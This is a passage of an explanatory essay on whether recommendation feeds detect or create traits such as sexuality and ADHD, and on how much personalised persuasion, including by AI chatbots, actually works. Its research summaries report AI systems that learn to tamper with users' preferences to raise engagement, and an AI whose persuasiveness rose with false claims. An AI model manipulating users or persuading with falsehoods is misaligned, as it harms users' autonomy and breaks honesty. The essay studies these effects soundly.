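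If the inferred diagnoses are mostly right, this study is the best evidence that software can sometimes detect a fact about people before they know it. The software relied on symptoms that people had already noticed. Someone who searched for yellow skin had seen that her skin was yellow, but she lacked the medical knowledge to connect it with the indigestion she had looked up in the spring. The model had learned that connection from hundreds of other patients. Sexual orientation is different because a woman needs no medical training to work out what her attraction to other women means, though she may have strong reasons to avoid the conclusion.

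A diagnosis is also a poor measure of self-recognition. A depressed man may recognise his illness years before he sees a doctor, or still deny it after the doctor has told him. The health records show when the doctor diagnosed the illness, but the date when the patient recognised it is as uncertain as it is in House's account.

None of these systems was a recommender. Most used words that people had chosen to write or search for, while a feed relies largely on what people watch. The closest thing to an engagement signal in this research is the liking of tweets. Kelley and colleagues found, as a secondary result, that the tweets people had liked predicted depression slightly better than the tweets they had written, explaining 2.6% of the variation compared with 1.0%. They suggest this may simply be because participants had liked more than three times as many tweets as they had posted.

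## The view that recommendations help form the trait

When a recommender predicts that a user will enjoy videos by bisexual women, it also shows her those videos, and they may change what she likes or how she thinks of herself. On the formation view, some feeds seem to have detected a trait before the user recognised it because their recommendations helped form it.

This could happen even if the original guess was poor and nobody intended the result. The system only has to show a user something often enough to affect her, then record the effect as a sign that the guess was right. The formation view also takes account of where people get their ideas about themselves. The columnist in The New European denies that Netflix made Ellie House bisexual, but we cannot tell from House's story alone whether or when she would have called herself bisexual without Netflix's recommendations.

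### What a recommendation might change

Recommendations certainly affect a user's attention, because she can't watch a video she never comes across. They may also change what she wants (a preference shift). They may change the label she uses for herself, or lead her to a self-diagnosis, a belief that she has a condition such as ADHD although no clinician has assessed her. Finally, they might change the trait itself, such as whom she is attracted to or whether she has the condition.

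Evidence for one of these changes is not evidence for the others. A woman who starts to call herself bisexual after a year of watching bisexual creators has changed her label, but she may have been attracted to women all along.

### A wrong guess that comes true

Suppose an app shows a new user 100 videos a day, each about either gardening or dance. She likes the two subjects equally and finishes 45% of the videos on each. The app wrongly guesses that she prefers gardening, so 60 of her first 100 videos are about gardening. Each day after that, it matches the mix to the videos she finished the day before. On the first day she finishes 27 gardening videos and 18 dance videos, a ratio of 60 to 40, so the second day's mix is the same. The app never corrects its mistake, but her tastes don't change.

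Suppose the feed also affects her tastes. Each day, the share of videos she finishes rises by two percentage points for the subject that filled most of her feed and falls by two points for the other.

| Day | Gardening videos shown | Share of gardening videos finished | Share of dance videos finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 45% | 45% |
| 3 | 62 | 49% | 41% |
| 5 | 72 | 53% | 37% |
| 7 | 85 | 57% | 33% |

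By the seventh day she really does prefer gardening, and an analyst who saw only that day's records would conclude that the app had guessed correctly. If it had guessed dance instead, the same woman would now prefer dance. (Real tastes presumably change much more slowly, if they change in this way at all.)

### Drift in simulated users

Computer scientists have studied such loops in more detail, but mostly with simulated users. In the four studies below, the researchers wrote the rule by which recommendations change people, so the results show what a recommender would do if people changed that way. The studies also concern preferences and opinions, not lasting traits.

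*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a "filter bubble", the system's narrow selection of content, from an "echo chamber", the strengthening or weakening of a user's interest through repeated exposure. In the paper's simulation, a user whose interest in an item is μ clicks on it with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ)). A click raises μ by a small amount δ, and ignoring the item lowers it by δ, so each showing changes her interest by δ(2p − 1) on average. If she has a 60% chance of clicking, her interest tends to grow, which makes the next click more likely, while at 40% it tends to shrink.

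Jiang and colleagues prove that an interest of this kind eventually grows or shrinks without limit if the system keeps showing the item forever. The proof requires that the interest changes by no more than a maximum amount at each step, that a strong enough interest rises on average by at least some fixed amount, and that a weak enough one falls on average by at least some fixed amount. Interest in a subject that the user gets tired of does not meet these conditions.

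They also compared five simulated recommenders. Users' interests drifted faster with a recommender that knew their current interests exactly than with two that had to learn them from clicks, and drifted slowest with random recommendations. If real users behaved like this, a feed that detected an interest accurately would also strengthen it more quickly, so detection and formation could both happen in the same account. The drift in this model is much more extreme than anything in the TikTok histories that Masood and colleagues collected, where users' top video groups changed from day to day.

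*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines why a system might change its users when nobody designed it to. If engineers score a news recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks, its score can improve because it makes better predictions or because its audience becomes easier to predict. The audience can become easier to predict if users' interests change or if the unpredictable users leave. The recommender therefore has an incentive to make its audience more predictable, in the sense that doing so would raise its score. Whether it learns to do so depends on how the engineers train it.

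Krueger and colleagues tested this with a small game in which a program can give up half a point now to gain a full point in the next round. They trained the program to maximise only the current round's score, so it should never have made this trade, and with the basic training method it almost never did. They then ran many copies side by side and regularly replaced the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. Copies that happened to make the trade scored higher and spread. With large populations, the programs often learned to make the trade, although the researchers had not changed any program's goal.

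The same training method had a similar effect in a simulated news service, where every article shown increased users' interest in its topic. The recommender became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained. Users leaving could also make a real feed look perceptive. If people who dislike queer videos stop using an app that keeps showing them such videos, the app will fit its remaining users better even though nobody's tastes have changed.

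### Measuring a preference shift

A company that wanted to avoid changing its users would need to predict the changes before it released a new recommender. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose training a model on records of what a system showed its users and what the users chose, then using the model to simulate how preferences would develop under the new recommender. They compare the result with "safe shifts", or changes they are willing to trust. They consider two standards of safety, one in which preferences stay where they started and another in which they undergo the "natural" shift that would occur if the recommendations were random.

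The value of an item to a user is the dot product of their vectors, as in matrix factorisation. An ordinary recommender that maximises engagement counts only the value according to the user's preferences at the time, so it can score well even if it has completely replaced the preferences she started with. Carroll and colleagues' version adds two more terms and maximises this sum for the items the user chooses:

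x · u(now) + x · u(start) + x · u(random)

Here x is the item's vector, u(now) is what the user prefers now, u(start) is what she preferred at the start, and u(random) is what she would have preferred after random recommendations.

The experiment used simulated users whose choices were easier to predict when they held some preferences than others. The table shows the average value of the chosen items by each of the three standards. A short-sighted recommender maximises the value of the next choice, and a long-horizon one maximises the total over the whole period.

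| Recommender | By current preferences | By starting preferences | By preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with the added terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender produced the most engagement, but the items it recommended had almost no value by the users' original preferences. It had shifted their preferences toward ones that were easier to satisfy. The short-sighted recommender caused a smaller shift in the same direction. Adding the two terms prevented most of the shift. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting loss of engagement slight, but it is about 30% in their figures.

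Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would benefit from changing its users, and they say real settings may differ. They also acknowledge that their method will flag some harmless changes. Suppose a feed helped a woman recognise that she was attracted to women, and she then wanted to watch more lesbian dramas. The method would flag her new preference if random recommendations would not have led to it.

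Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, examine systems trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error to maximise their total reward over time. They call it "user tampering" when such a system manipulates a user's opinions to increase long-term engagement. A system can learn to tamper if its recommendations can affect a user's opinions in ways that would raise its expected reward. It exploits tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that it would not have made after the same training in a world where recommendations did not affect people's preferences.

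In one simulation, a recommender makes 30 suggestions to each user, drawn from left-wing, centrist and right-wing news sources. One simulated user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Every right-wing article she sees makes her more likely to click on left-wing ones later, a rule based loosely on research into polarisation on social media. The trained recommender began with mostly centrist and left-wing articles, and her responses revealed her leaning. It then showed her mainly right-wing articles, though she rarely clicked on them, and this made her more responsive to the left-wing articles it recommended afterwards. The recommender tampered with the preferences of every type of user except the centrist.

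According to Kasirzadeh and Evans, Facebook and other large platforms have begun to use reinforcement learning in their recommenders. TikTok also has the long-term goal of keeping people coming back, according to the internal document described earlier. Real systems may therefore have an incentive to change their users, but that does not show that they have learned to. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice.

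### Advertisements as labels

Experiments show that a recommendation can affect what people say they like. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), three music recommenders of differing accuracy indicated whether participants would like or dislike each song. Participants then heard the song and rated it from 1 to 9. The recommenders' cues influenced the ratings, depending on how much participants trusted the system, and greater trust strengthened the effect of a "dislike" cue. Participants still rated songs they already liked much higher than songs they already disliked. They gave their ratings moments after the cue, so the experiment does not show that anyone's taste in music changed permanently.

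Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) provide better evidence for a change of label in *An Audience of One*, a study of behaviourally targeted advertisements, which companies choose based on a person's online activity. In one experiment, described in Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016), 188 students browsed the internet for ten minutes and then saw an advertisement for an invented restaurant serving "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". The researchers told some students that the advertisement was based on their browsing, told others that it was based on details such as their age and gender, and gave a third group no explanation.

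All the students saw the same advertisement, but those who believed it reflected their browsing were more likely to say it implied they had sophisticated tastes in food. They were also more likely to say they would buy a discount voucher for the restaurant. Targeting by age and gender did not have this effect on interest in the voucher. In another experiment, people who thought an advertisement for an environmentally friendly product reflected their behaviour saw themselves as "greener", and were then more willing to donate to an environmental cause.

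Summers and colleagues think this happens because a targeted advertisement acts as an implied label. In The Conversation's *Online ads know who you are, but can they change you too?*, they compare it with a study in which people who had just given to charity were more likely to give again if someone called them charitable. Recommendations could work the same way. TikTok users widely believe that their feeds reflect their behaviour, so a woman whose feed fills with bisexual creators may conclude that the app has classified her as bisexual. Since all the students saw the same restaurant advertisement, her belief could affect her even if the app had inferred nothing.

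The experiments also suggest a limit to this effect. Targeted advertisements for outdoor products did not change how people saw themselves if they had no interest in outdoor activities. Someone who hikes occasionally might come to feel more outdoorsy, but someone who never hikes will probably reject the label. By analogy, a feed full of lesbian creators would be most likely to influence women who already had some reason to think the label might fit. On the detection view, these are also the women in whom there was something to detect.

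This analogy is uncertain, because calling oneself bisexual has far greater consequences than admitting to sophisticated tastes in food. It can put family relationships at risk, so persuading people probably takes much more than an advertisement. But a feed can repeat a suggestion hundreds of times, whereas the students saw the restaurant advertisement once.

A label that people accept in an experiment may not last. *Adding Insult to Algorithm* (Petro, 2020) reviews research that distinguishes a fairly stable core self-concept from a "working" one, which varies with the situation. Experiments like these usually measure the working self-concept. A student may feel sophisticated for a few minutes after seeing an advertisement without acquiring a lasting trait.

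Petro also describes how people react to mistaken inferences. In a 2018 study by Eslami and colleagues, participants looked at the interests an advertising system had assigned to them. When an interest was wrong, many looked for something they had done that could justify it instead of saying the system was mistaken. A user who does the same with her feed may find evidence for almost any label, since nearly everyone can remember admiring a friend or forgetting an appointment.

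### Self-diagnosis

A video about ADHD can suggest a label more directly than an advertisement can, because it may name the condition and list signs that many viewers will recognise in themselves through the Barnum effect. A user who suspects she has ADHD is also likely to watch more videos about it, if only to check. The feed may then show her more, as it did for the accounts that lingered on mental-health videos in Jamie and colleagues' audit.

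This loop could convince people that they have the condition whether or not they do. It could change a 30-year-old woman's belief about whether she has ADHD, perhaps by making her remember ordinary childhood forgetfulness as a symptom, but it could not cause ADHD, because the diagnosis requires symptoms that began in childhood. Depression and anxiety, however, can begin or get worse at any age, and months of distressing videos could plausibly contribute. In that case, the feed would have changed her health as well as the label she uses.

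Petro's own experiment bears on whether people accept unwelcome labels of this kind. She assigned 120 people to see favourable or unfavourable advertisements, personalised or not, or no advertisements. The unfavourable ones, such as those for weight-loss products or wrinkle creams, draw attention to something viewers may dislike about themselves. Petro found some support for the view that personalised unfavourable advertisements temporarily change how people see themselves, even when the advertisements do not refer to anything specific the person has done. This evidence is weak because each of the five groups had only about 24 people, and it concerns shortcomings that people can readily notice, not psychiatric conditions.

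To find out how often feeds lead people to misdiagnose themselves, researchers could randomly vary how many ADHD videos participants see, later ask them whether they think they have ADHD, and have clinicians assess all of them. Assessing only those who come to believe they have ADHD would miss participants who have it but don't know it, and would leave the researchers without a comparison group.

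### Straight users with queer feeds

*Big data see through you* (2023) draws on two years of online observation and interviews with 18 straight and same-sex-oriented users of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. It reports that Douyin recommends queer videos to straight users, and videos made by straight men to queer viewers. In an earlier piece from the same research, Global Digital Cultures' *Big data sees through you* (2021), one interviewee, Loki, calls the recommendations "scandalously precise". He says they go beyond broad categories such as gender and pick up preferences for a certain age range or body shape.

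The Douyin study argues that what people watch can reveal or encourage an "erotic curiosity" they cannot yet name. On this account, sexual identity develops through the interaction of desire, videos, other people and the recommender, and is not simply fixed before a user joins. The study describes how people come to understand their sexuality, but it does not show that Douyin changed whom anyone was attracted to, because interviews can record how people interpret their feeds but not how they would have felt without those feeds.

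The straight users also make it less clear that a queer feed reveals its owner's orientation. Some may have an attraction they have not recognised, while others may be curious, amused or misclassified. They resemble the straight comparison group that the Australian study lacked, but 18 interviews are too few to show how common they are.

### Words for an existing feeling

Many users who credit TikTok with changing them describe something smaller than a change of orientation. Heggestad discusses a short song about coming out as bisexual that the singer Sarah Barrios posted on TikTok in 2021. She sings that TikTok "made me gay", but also that she had always known she wasn't straight. The song drew more than 5,000 comments, mostly from people who agreed or recognised their own experience, though some objected that an app could not make anyone gay. By her own account, Barrios already knew something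 about her attraction, so TikTok changed how she described it or how ready she was to say it.

Heggestad accepts that TikTok can affect how people understand themselves, but warns that single-cause explanations resemble the conservative accusation that media "groom" young people into being gay. He also points out that institutions influenced sexual labels long before recommenders existed. The philosopher Michel Foucault described how medicine, law and religion pressed people in the nineteenth century to confess to sexual deviance, and how those people later used the same medical vocabulary to demand acceptance. A person can use a word learned from an outside source to describe her own feelings.

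On this view, the trait came first and the feed helped the user find a label for it. That would explain why Barrios's two claims do not feel contradictory to the people who agreed with her. It would also explain why a feed can seem to have identified the trait before the user did. A user who has felt an attraction for years may come across the right word for it in a video and later remember that as the moment of discovery. But someone whose feed had persuaded her of a label might also come to believe that she had always felt that way, so her account does not settle whether the trait came first.

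### Experiments that changed the recommendations

Researchers can avoid relying on memory by randomly changing what people see. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a YouTube-like site and manipulated its recommendations to imitate the "filter bubbles" and "rabbit holes" that many people blame for political polarisation. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes and then answered survey questions about their views, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. Liu and colleagues found that more partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect.

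This is a serious problem for strong versions of the formation view. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulations assume that each opposing article makes a user more partisan, but real people's political attitudes hardly moved. Some other studies link the use of algorithmic platforms to polarisation, but *Putting ‘filter bubble’ effects to the test* (2025) points out that it has been unclear whether ideological filtering of the news causes that link.

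Users' own choices may also matter more than recommendations. In *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024), Manoel Ribeiro, who co-authored a study of YouTube, says that a person who followed its recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than in typical use. His claim is about what people watch, not what they come to believe, but it suggests that some people who end up with extreme feeds went looking for extreme videos.

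The YouTube experiments are less informative about feeds that people use for months. The TikTok users in Masood and colleagues' study saw hundreds of videos a day, so 23 minutes is a small fraction of their exposure. Many adults have also held their political views for years and have heard the arguments before, while a young woman who has never considered whether she might be bisexual may have no settled belief to defend. But sexual attraction may be even harder to change than a political view, because it is not an opinion that a video can argue her out of.

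Averages can also hide large effects on a few people. If a feed moved one person in 200 by two points on a seven-point scale and did not affect anyone else, the average would change by only 0.01 points, which an experiment of this size would be unlikely to detect. The stories about Netflix and TikTok might come from such people. But this argument can support only a weak version of the formation view, in which recommendations rarely change how people see themselves.

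A long experiment could distinguish the remaining possibilities. Suppose an app randomly gave half of its new users more queer videos for a year, and researchers followed both halves for ten years. If the videos only supplied words for existing feelings, the first group would adopt new labels sooner, but the second would eventually catch up. If the videos led people to labels they would never otherwise have adopted, the difference would last. To show that the videos changed orientation, researchers would also have to find a lasting difference in attraction and rule out that the videos had only made people more willing to report their attractions.

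## Whether knowing a trait makes persuasion stronger

A feed may change its users without anyone intending it, but an advertiser or a political campaign could also deliberately use an inferred trait to persuade them. Personalised persuasion means adapting a message to what the persuader knows or has inferred about the recipient.

Researchers disagree about how much more persuasive a message becomes when it is adapted to a person's traits. Some hold that different people respond to different appeals, so anyone who knows a person's traits can steer them. Others hold that a good general message works about equally well on nearly everyone. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the findings on personalised persuasion by AI as conflicting.

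### What a persuader stands to gain

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, argues that it is more useful to ask which kind of personalisation helps, and by how much, than whether personalisation can help at all. A persuader who knows something about the audience can either use that information or ignore it and send the general message.

The gain from knowing a trait depends on how differently people respond and on how accurately the persuader can tell them apart. Suppose half of a charity's audience is introverted and half is extraverted. A quiet appeal persuades 6% of introverts and 4% of extraverts, a lively appeal does the reverse, and a general appeal persuades 5.5% of both. A charity that knew everyone's personality would persuade 60 people in 1,000, compared with 55 for the general appeal. If its guesses were right only 70% of the time, it would persuade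 54, one fewer than the general appeal. With these invented numbers, tailoring works better than the general appeal only if more than 75% of the guesses are right.

A company can therefore infer a trait better than chance and still gain no persuasive power from it.

### Facebook advertisements matched to personality

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) provides the best-known evidence that tailoring works. It reports three advertising campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers used Likes as a substitute. They used the myPersonality data to calculate the average personality of the people behind each Like, then chose Likes typical of people at either extreme of a trait. For example, they treated people who had liked "Stargate"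 as introverted and people who had liked "Making People Laugh" as extraverted.

The researchers wrote some advertisements for a British beauty retailer to appeal to introverted women and others to appeal to extraverted women, then showed both kinds to both audiences. They did the same for a crossword app, using openness, the preference for novelty over convention. They showed advertisements for a puzzle game only to players of similar games, who were on average introverted. For that campaign, they compared the company's usual advertisement, which promised "intense action", with one that offered a puzzle to wind down with after a hard day.

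The paper's abstract reports up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases. Its counts also allow a calculation of how many people in every thousand acted differently:

| Campaign | People reached | Outcome | Matched advertisement, per 1,000 | Other advertisement, per 1,000 | Difference per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer | 3,129,993 | Purchases | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Crossword app | 84,176 | Installations | 6.6 | 5.1 | 1.5 |
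| Puzzle game | 534,250 | Installations | 3.7 | 3.2 | 0.5 |

The retailer's increase of about half in purchases amounted to one extra purchase for every 19,000 or so women who saw a matched advertisement. Matching made no difference to clicks. The crossword app's gain came entirely from people low in openness. Among people high in openness, the matched advertisement did slightly worse than the mismatched one, though chance could explain the difference.

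Small effects can still matter to someone who can reach millions of people cheaply. Matz and colleagues give the example of a casino that targets advertisements at people whose traits are associated with pathological gambling. They also call their estimates conservative, because they judged each person by a single Like rather than a full history. By contrast, Sharp, Danenberg and Bellman (2018), in *Psychological targeting*, argue that Matz and colleagues' findings refute their own case.

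### Who saw which advertisement

Critics of the Facebook campaigns also objected that Facebook did not assign users to advertisements at random. It shows each advertisement to the people it predicts will respond, so two advertisements aimed at the same audience can reach different kinds of people. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) warns advertisers that the platforms' own comparison tests have this problem.

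Suppose keen shoppers buy 5% of the time whichever advertisement they see, and everyone else buys 1% of the time. If Facebook's system sends one advertisement to a group that is 60% keen shoppers and another to a group that is 20%, the sales rates will be 3.4% and 1.8%. The first advertisement appears almost twice as persuasive as the second, although neither has changed anyone's behaviour.

In defence of the campaigns, it seems unlikely that this would favour the matched advertisement again and again, in studies of different designs. If Facebook had simply found better customers for one of the retailer's advertisements, that advertisement should have done better with both audiences. Instead, each did better with the audience it was written for. This is a good reply, but it does not rule out that Facebook's system found likely buyers more easily when advertisement and audience matched. It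 also does not apply to the puzzle game, which had only one audience, so the calmer advertisement may simply have been better. (The researchers say that further analysis suggests this is not the whole explanation.)

In the crossword campaign, the matched advertisement reached about 18,200 people in the low-openness audience, and the mismatched one reached about 8,900. A random split of the audience would not normally produce such unequal numbers. The difference gives some reason to suspect that the two advertisements reached different kinds of people, though it does not prove this.

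People who Liked *Stargate* may respond to a calm advertisement because of their age or sense of humour rather than their introversion. The campaigns are therefore fair evidence that advertisers can sell slightly more by matching messages to Likes, but weaker evidence that personality was the reason.

### Advertisements rated by people with known personalities

Researchers can avoid Facebook's delivery system by giving people a personality questionnaire and then showing them advertisements directly. In one study in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, participants rated iPhone advertisements that an AI system had written for different personalities. After seeing the advertisement for extraverts, participants were willing to pay about $33 more for each standard deviation they scored higher on extraversion. For openness, the corresponding increase was $19,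 which could be due to chance.

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* used four British samples of 440 to 804 people, who each rated the persuasiveness of ten political advertisements. People can rate an advertisement as persuasive without being persuaded by it. The paper cites a meta-analysis in which such ratings correlated at 0.41 with measures of attitudes or intentions, so the two shared only about 17% of their variation.

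If the advantage is real, telling people they are being targeted may not protect them. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* found that advertisements matched to people's openness kept an advantage even with a warning.

### Where the figure of 81% comes from

The most often quoted figure on personalised persuasion by AI, 81.2%, comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). The working paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), gave it as 81.7%. In the study, 900 Americans held ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either another person or GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender,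 age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

The researchers compared the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent afterwards, using debates between two people without personal information as the reference:

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
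|---|---|---|
| Person with the six facts | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without them | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with them | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

The 81% figure therefore compares GPT-4 with personal information to human opponents without it, so it combines the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 that information. Isolating the second effect requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the information.

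The 2025 paper reported that this difference was statistically significant (P = 0.04), but the calculation contained an error. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) give the difference as 48.7% (confidence interval −2.9% to +127.6%, P = 0.07). They now say the comparison cannot establish that personalisation adds to GPT-4's general ability to persuade, and suggest that the groups were too small to tell.

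Expressing the effect as odds also makes it sound larger than it is. Suppose 300 people in 1,000 would end up agreeing with a human opponent who knew nothing about them. Raising their odds of 300 to 700 by 81% gives about 437 people, or 137 more. If instead 300 in 1,000 would agree with GPT-4 when it had no facts about them, the corrected estimate implies that the facts would persuade another 89, with a confidence interval from six fewer to 194 more. An effect of 89 in 1,000 would be large, but the experiment is also compatible with no effect.

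It is unclear how GPT-4 could have used the facts about its opponents. Salvi and colleagues found little difference in style between its tailored and untailored arguments, and suspect that it chose different issues to raise. For example, it might have mentioned the price of school uniforms to an unemployed opponent. People who received the same facts did not become more persuasive, but they had no extra time to think about how to use them.

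### Experiments in which tailoring added little

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 data about each participant and had it write them a political message. The messages were persuasive, but those tailored to the reader were not detectably more persuasive than generic ones. The researchers suggest that the influence of such models may come from their generic messages.

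The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz cautioned in a letter against treating this as proof that AI cannot improve personalised persuasion. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024). They had tested one model with one way of prompting it, and had already written that their result might be a lower bound, meaning that better tailoring might work.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage from customising messages on controversial American issues or from letting people interact with the model.

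An experiment that finds no difference may be too small to detect one. This is less of a concern with *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), in which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 participants and 707 political issues. They measured the effect of personalisation alongside several other things that might make a model more persuasive, including its size and post-training, the further training that adjusts how a model responds after it has learned from a large body of text. They also instructed some models to argue by giving information.

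The preprint *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that both simple and sophisticated personalisation had smaller effects on persuasion than model size, post-training or instructing the model to use information. It estimates that making a model ten times larger would add about 1.6 percentage points to its persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o with different post-training differed in persuasive effect by 3.5 points. Changes that increased the density of information in a conversation also tended to increase persuasion.

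These results suggest that an operator who wanted a more persuasive chatbot would gain more by improving its training or giving it more facts than by profiling its users, though they do not show that tailoring is useless.

### Beating experts without a profile

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows that AI can be more persuasive than elite debaters without using personal data. The study compared AI models with members of the public, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions, across 18,978 text conversations. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000, but the AI moved attitudes 4.6 percentage points further than they did.

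Personal data does not appear to have contributed to this result. The researchers instructed the models to persuade by providing information, and the paper describes no condition in which a model received a profile of the person it was talking to. Both the models and the human persuaders could respond to what people wrote during the conversation.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, so false claims seem to have helped too.

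The effect of these conversations was large at first. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders. In a separate experiment where people could give away part of a £1 bonus, the AI raised donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, the AI had no detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

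Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI may have succeeded because people who hear more arguments are more likely to hear one that suits them, though their data cannot separate this from other explanations. If they are right, people do respond to different appeals, as supporters of tailoring believe, but a persuader who can offer 37 claims in 15 minutes has less need to know in advance which one will work.

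### Why the results differ

The main experiments tested different things:

| Study | What the persuader knew | Form | Outcome | Comparison | Effect of tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, beauty retailer | One Like | Advertisement | Purchases | Advertisement for the opposite personality | Up by half, from a tiny base |
| Salvi and colleagues, as corrected | Six demographic facts | Ten-minute debate | Agreement | GPT-4 without the facts | Perhaps large, perhaps none |
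| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographic details | Written message | Political attitude | Message written for anyone | None detected |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Simple and more sophisticated profiles | Conversation | Political attitude | Conversation without tailoring | Smaller than that of size, training or information |

The choice of comparison probably accounts for some of the disagreement. The retailer's matched advertisements were compared with advertisements written for the opposite personality, and those may have put people off. In the charity example, the matched appeal persuades 20 more people per thousand than the mismatched one, but only five more than the general appeal. Of the Facebook campaigns, only the one for the puzzle game compared the matched version with an ordinary advertisement, and the matched version raised installations by about 15%.

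The effect of tailoring also depends on what the persuader knows about the person. Age and education are weak guides to which argument on a given policy will persuade someone, so demographic tailoring may be a poor test of how much a psychological profile could help. Salvi and colleagues expect tailoring to personality traits to have stronger effects, but they did not test this. Knowing what a person believes about the subject may be more useful than knowing their demographics or personality. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes conversations in which GPT-4 addressed the conspiracy theory each participant believed. Belief in the theories fell by about 21%, and the effect was still present two months later. Participants had stated their beliefs, so GPT-4 did not have to infer a trait.

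Message length might explain why GPT-4's tailoring looked promising in the debates but added little elsewhere. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each of three stages, so it had room for very few arguments and would have gained more from choosing the right ones. A model that can write several hundred words at a time can include all the arguments. An experiment that varied both reply length and the personal data could test this explanation.

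Finally, buying lotion and changing one's mind about a policy are different outcomes. Tastes in advertising may vary with personality more than responses to evidence do. A purchase is also a real action, whereas a rating given straight after a conversation may not last. But an advertisement may lead someone to install a free app they were already inclined to try, which is weak evidence that it could change a belief they care about.

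### Traits the person has not recognised

None of these experiments tested persuasion based on a trait that the person did not know they had, and such tests appear to be rare. Participants reported their own age, politics and personality or, in the Facebook campaigns, liked pages that suggested a trait most people would recognise in themselves, such as enjoying parties. There is therefore almost no direct evidence for or against the claim that a system becomes more persuasive by recognising someone's sexuality before they do.

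A trait that people don't recognise in themselves plausibly gives a persuader more power than one they know about, because they are less likely to guard against it. Someone who knows that she is impulsive can be wary of an offer that expires in ten minutes, but an impulsive person who considers herself cautious may see no need. Harari's imaginary teenager responds to the shirtless man in the Coca-Cola advertisement without knowing why, so he cannot correct for his response.

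Persuasion may also be less effective when a person has not recognised the trait. A message that appeals to an identity, such as an invitation to join other bisexual women, may mean little to a woman who considers herself straight. Similarly, the outdoor-themed advertisements that Summers and colleagues tested did not make uninterested people feel outdoorsy. An unrecognised attraction might therefore make a woman more responsive to a picture but not to a slogan about who she is.

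*Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* tests a closely related question. In one experiment, some participants answered eight questions about extraversion and learned how they compared with other people, before the researchers tested whether they could spot advertisements aimed at their personality. The experiment treats self-knowledge as a possible defence. But the feedback came from the participants' own answers, so it could not tell them much about a trait they had failed to notice. People who detect a targeted advertisement may also still be persuaded by it.

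A direct test would need a trait that researchers can measure without relying on self-report. For example, they could measure impulsiveness with a behavioural task and also ask participants how impulsive they think they are. They would then randomly give each participant a general offer or one designed for impulsive people, and tell half of them their task result before the offer. If the tailored offer worked best on impulsive people who thought they were cautious, and lost its advantage once they knew their result, that would be evidence that knowing a trait before the person does gives a persuader power. The same experiment would be much harder to justify with sexual orientation, because the researchers would have to tell some participants something about their sexuality that they had not asked to know and that might be wrong.

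## What chatbots infer from conversation

A recommender infers traits from what people watch and click. A chatbot often has more direct evidence, because users write to it about their work, their health and the people they live with. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict how a text will continue.

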